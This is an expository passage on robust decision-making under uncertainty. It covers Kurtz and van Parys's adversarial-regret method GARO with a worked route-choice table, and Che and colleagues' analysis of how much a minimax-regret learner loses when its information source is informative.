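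Kurtz and van Parys support this objection with the example of placing a service hub when the distribution of customers is uncertain and cost is squared distance. Wherever the hub is, part of the cost comes from how spread out the customers are. Regret subtracts the best achievable cost, which includes the same part, so it measures only how far the hub is from the customers' true average position. In their example, the regret-minimising hub had a higher cost than the unadjusted one under the predicted distribution and a higher worst-case cost at every size of error. The objection is convincing for someone who needs protection from bad outcomes, but less so for someone who would regret a missed gain as much as an equal loss.

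### When the size of the error is unknown

Many modern prediction methods are usually accurate but have no useful limit on their errors. A small radius may therefore give no protection, while a radius large enough to be certain may give a guarantee too weak to be useful. Kurtz and van Parys compare a decision with the best worst-case decision at each radius and call the difference adversarial regret. Their method, GARO, chooses the decision that keeps this difference small at every radius in a range. Unlike ordinary regret, adversarial regret does not count gains in good models.

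Suppose a planner can choose among three routes. The bold route is worth 10 if the planner's model is right and loses up to 3 per unit of model error. The middle route is worth 9 and loses up to 1.5 per unit. The safe route is always worth 6. The table shows how far each route's worst-case value falls below the best worst-case value.

| Size of error | Best worst-case value | Bold | Middle | Safe |
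|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Planning for no error leads to the bold route, and planning for an error of 3 leads to the safe one. GARO chooses the middle route, whose worst-case value is never more than 1.5 below the best that could be guaranteed if the size of the error were known. Each route's worst-case value falls linearly with the error in this example, so checking the two ends of the range is enough to confirm this bound.

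The planner can let the permitted shortfall grow with the error. One version makes the permitted shortfall proportional to the lowest achievable worst-case cost. Kurtz and van Parys show that this version generalises a 1993 method by Lepskii for estimating a quantity when the difficulty of the problem is unknown. In that estimation problem, the estimate's error is at most about twice the bound achievable if the difficulty were known.

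In the purchasing problem with normally distributed prices, GARO balanced average and worst-case cost better than ordinary worst-case planning did, while ordinary regret minimisation with larger sets led to very high costs. Kurtz and van Parys chose the settings for every method based on preliminary experiments. With GARO, the result no longer depends on guessing one radius, but a user still has to choose the range of errors and how fast the permitted shortfall grows. GARO also doesn't guarantee a small shortfall, because there may be no decision that does well across the whole range.

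### The price of robustness

Che and colleagues measure how much a learner loses by minimising maximum regret when the source turns out to be informative. The learner sees n independent signals, each correct with an unknown probability between one half and 1. In a large sample, Nature's best reply is to mix a worthless source with one that is correct with probability about ½ + 0.8/√n, which is 50.8 per cent for 10,000 signals. Because this probability falls towards one half as n grows, the learner remains in doubt however large the sample, and maximum regret never falls to zero.

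Real sources don't usually get worse as the sample grows. If the probability of a correct signal is fixed at p, the learner eventually finds the truth, but more slowly than someone who knows p. Leaving out constant factors, Che and colleagues show that the expected squared errors shrink as

$$e^{-3.2\,(2p-1)\sqrt n}\ \text{ for the robust learner,}\qquad e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(1/2\,\|\,p)}\ \text{ or faster for the informed one.}$$

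Here the KL divergence is between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability p. Multiplying the sample size by 100 multiplies the robust learner's exponent by 10 and the informed learner's by 100. The robust learner falls behind because it consistently underweights the evidence.

The size of this disadvantage depends on the accuracy someone needs. For a source that is correct 60 per cent of the time, the two exponents both reach about 20 at about 1,000 signals. An error of e^(−20) is roughly one in 500 million, so on these rates alone the robust learner falls behind only after both errors are negligible for most purposes. In smaller samples, the constant factors that the rates omit can matter more.
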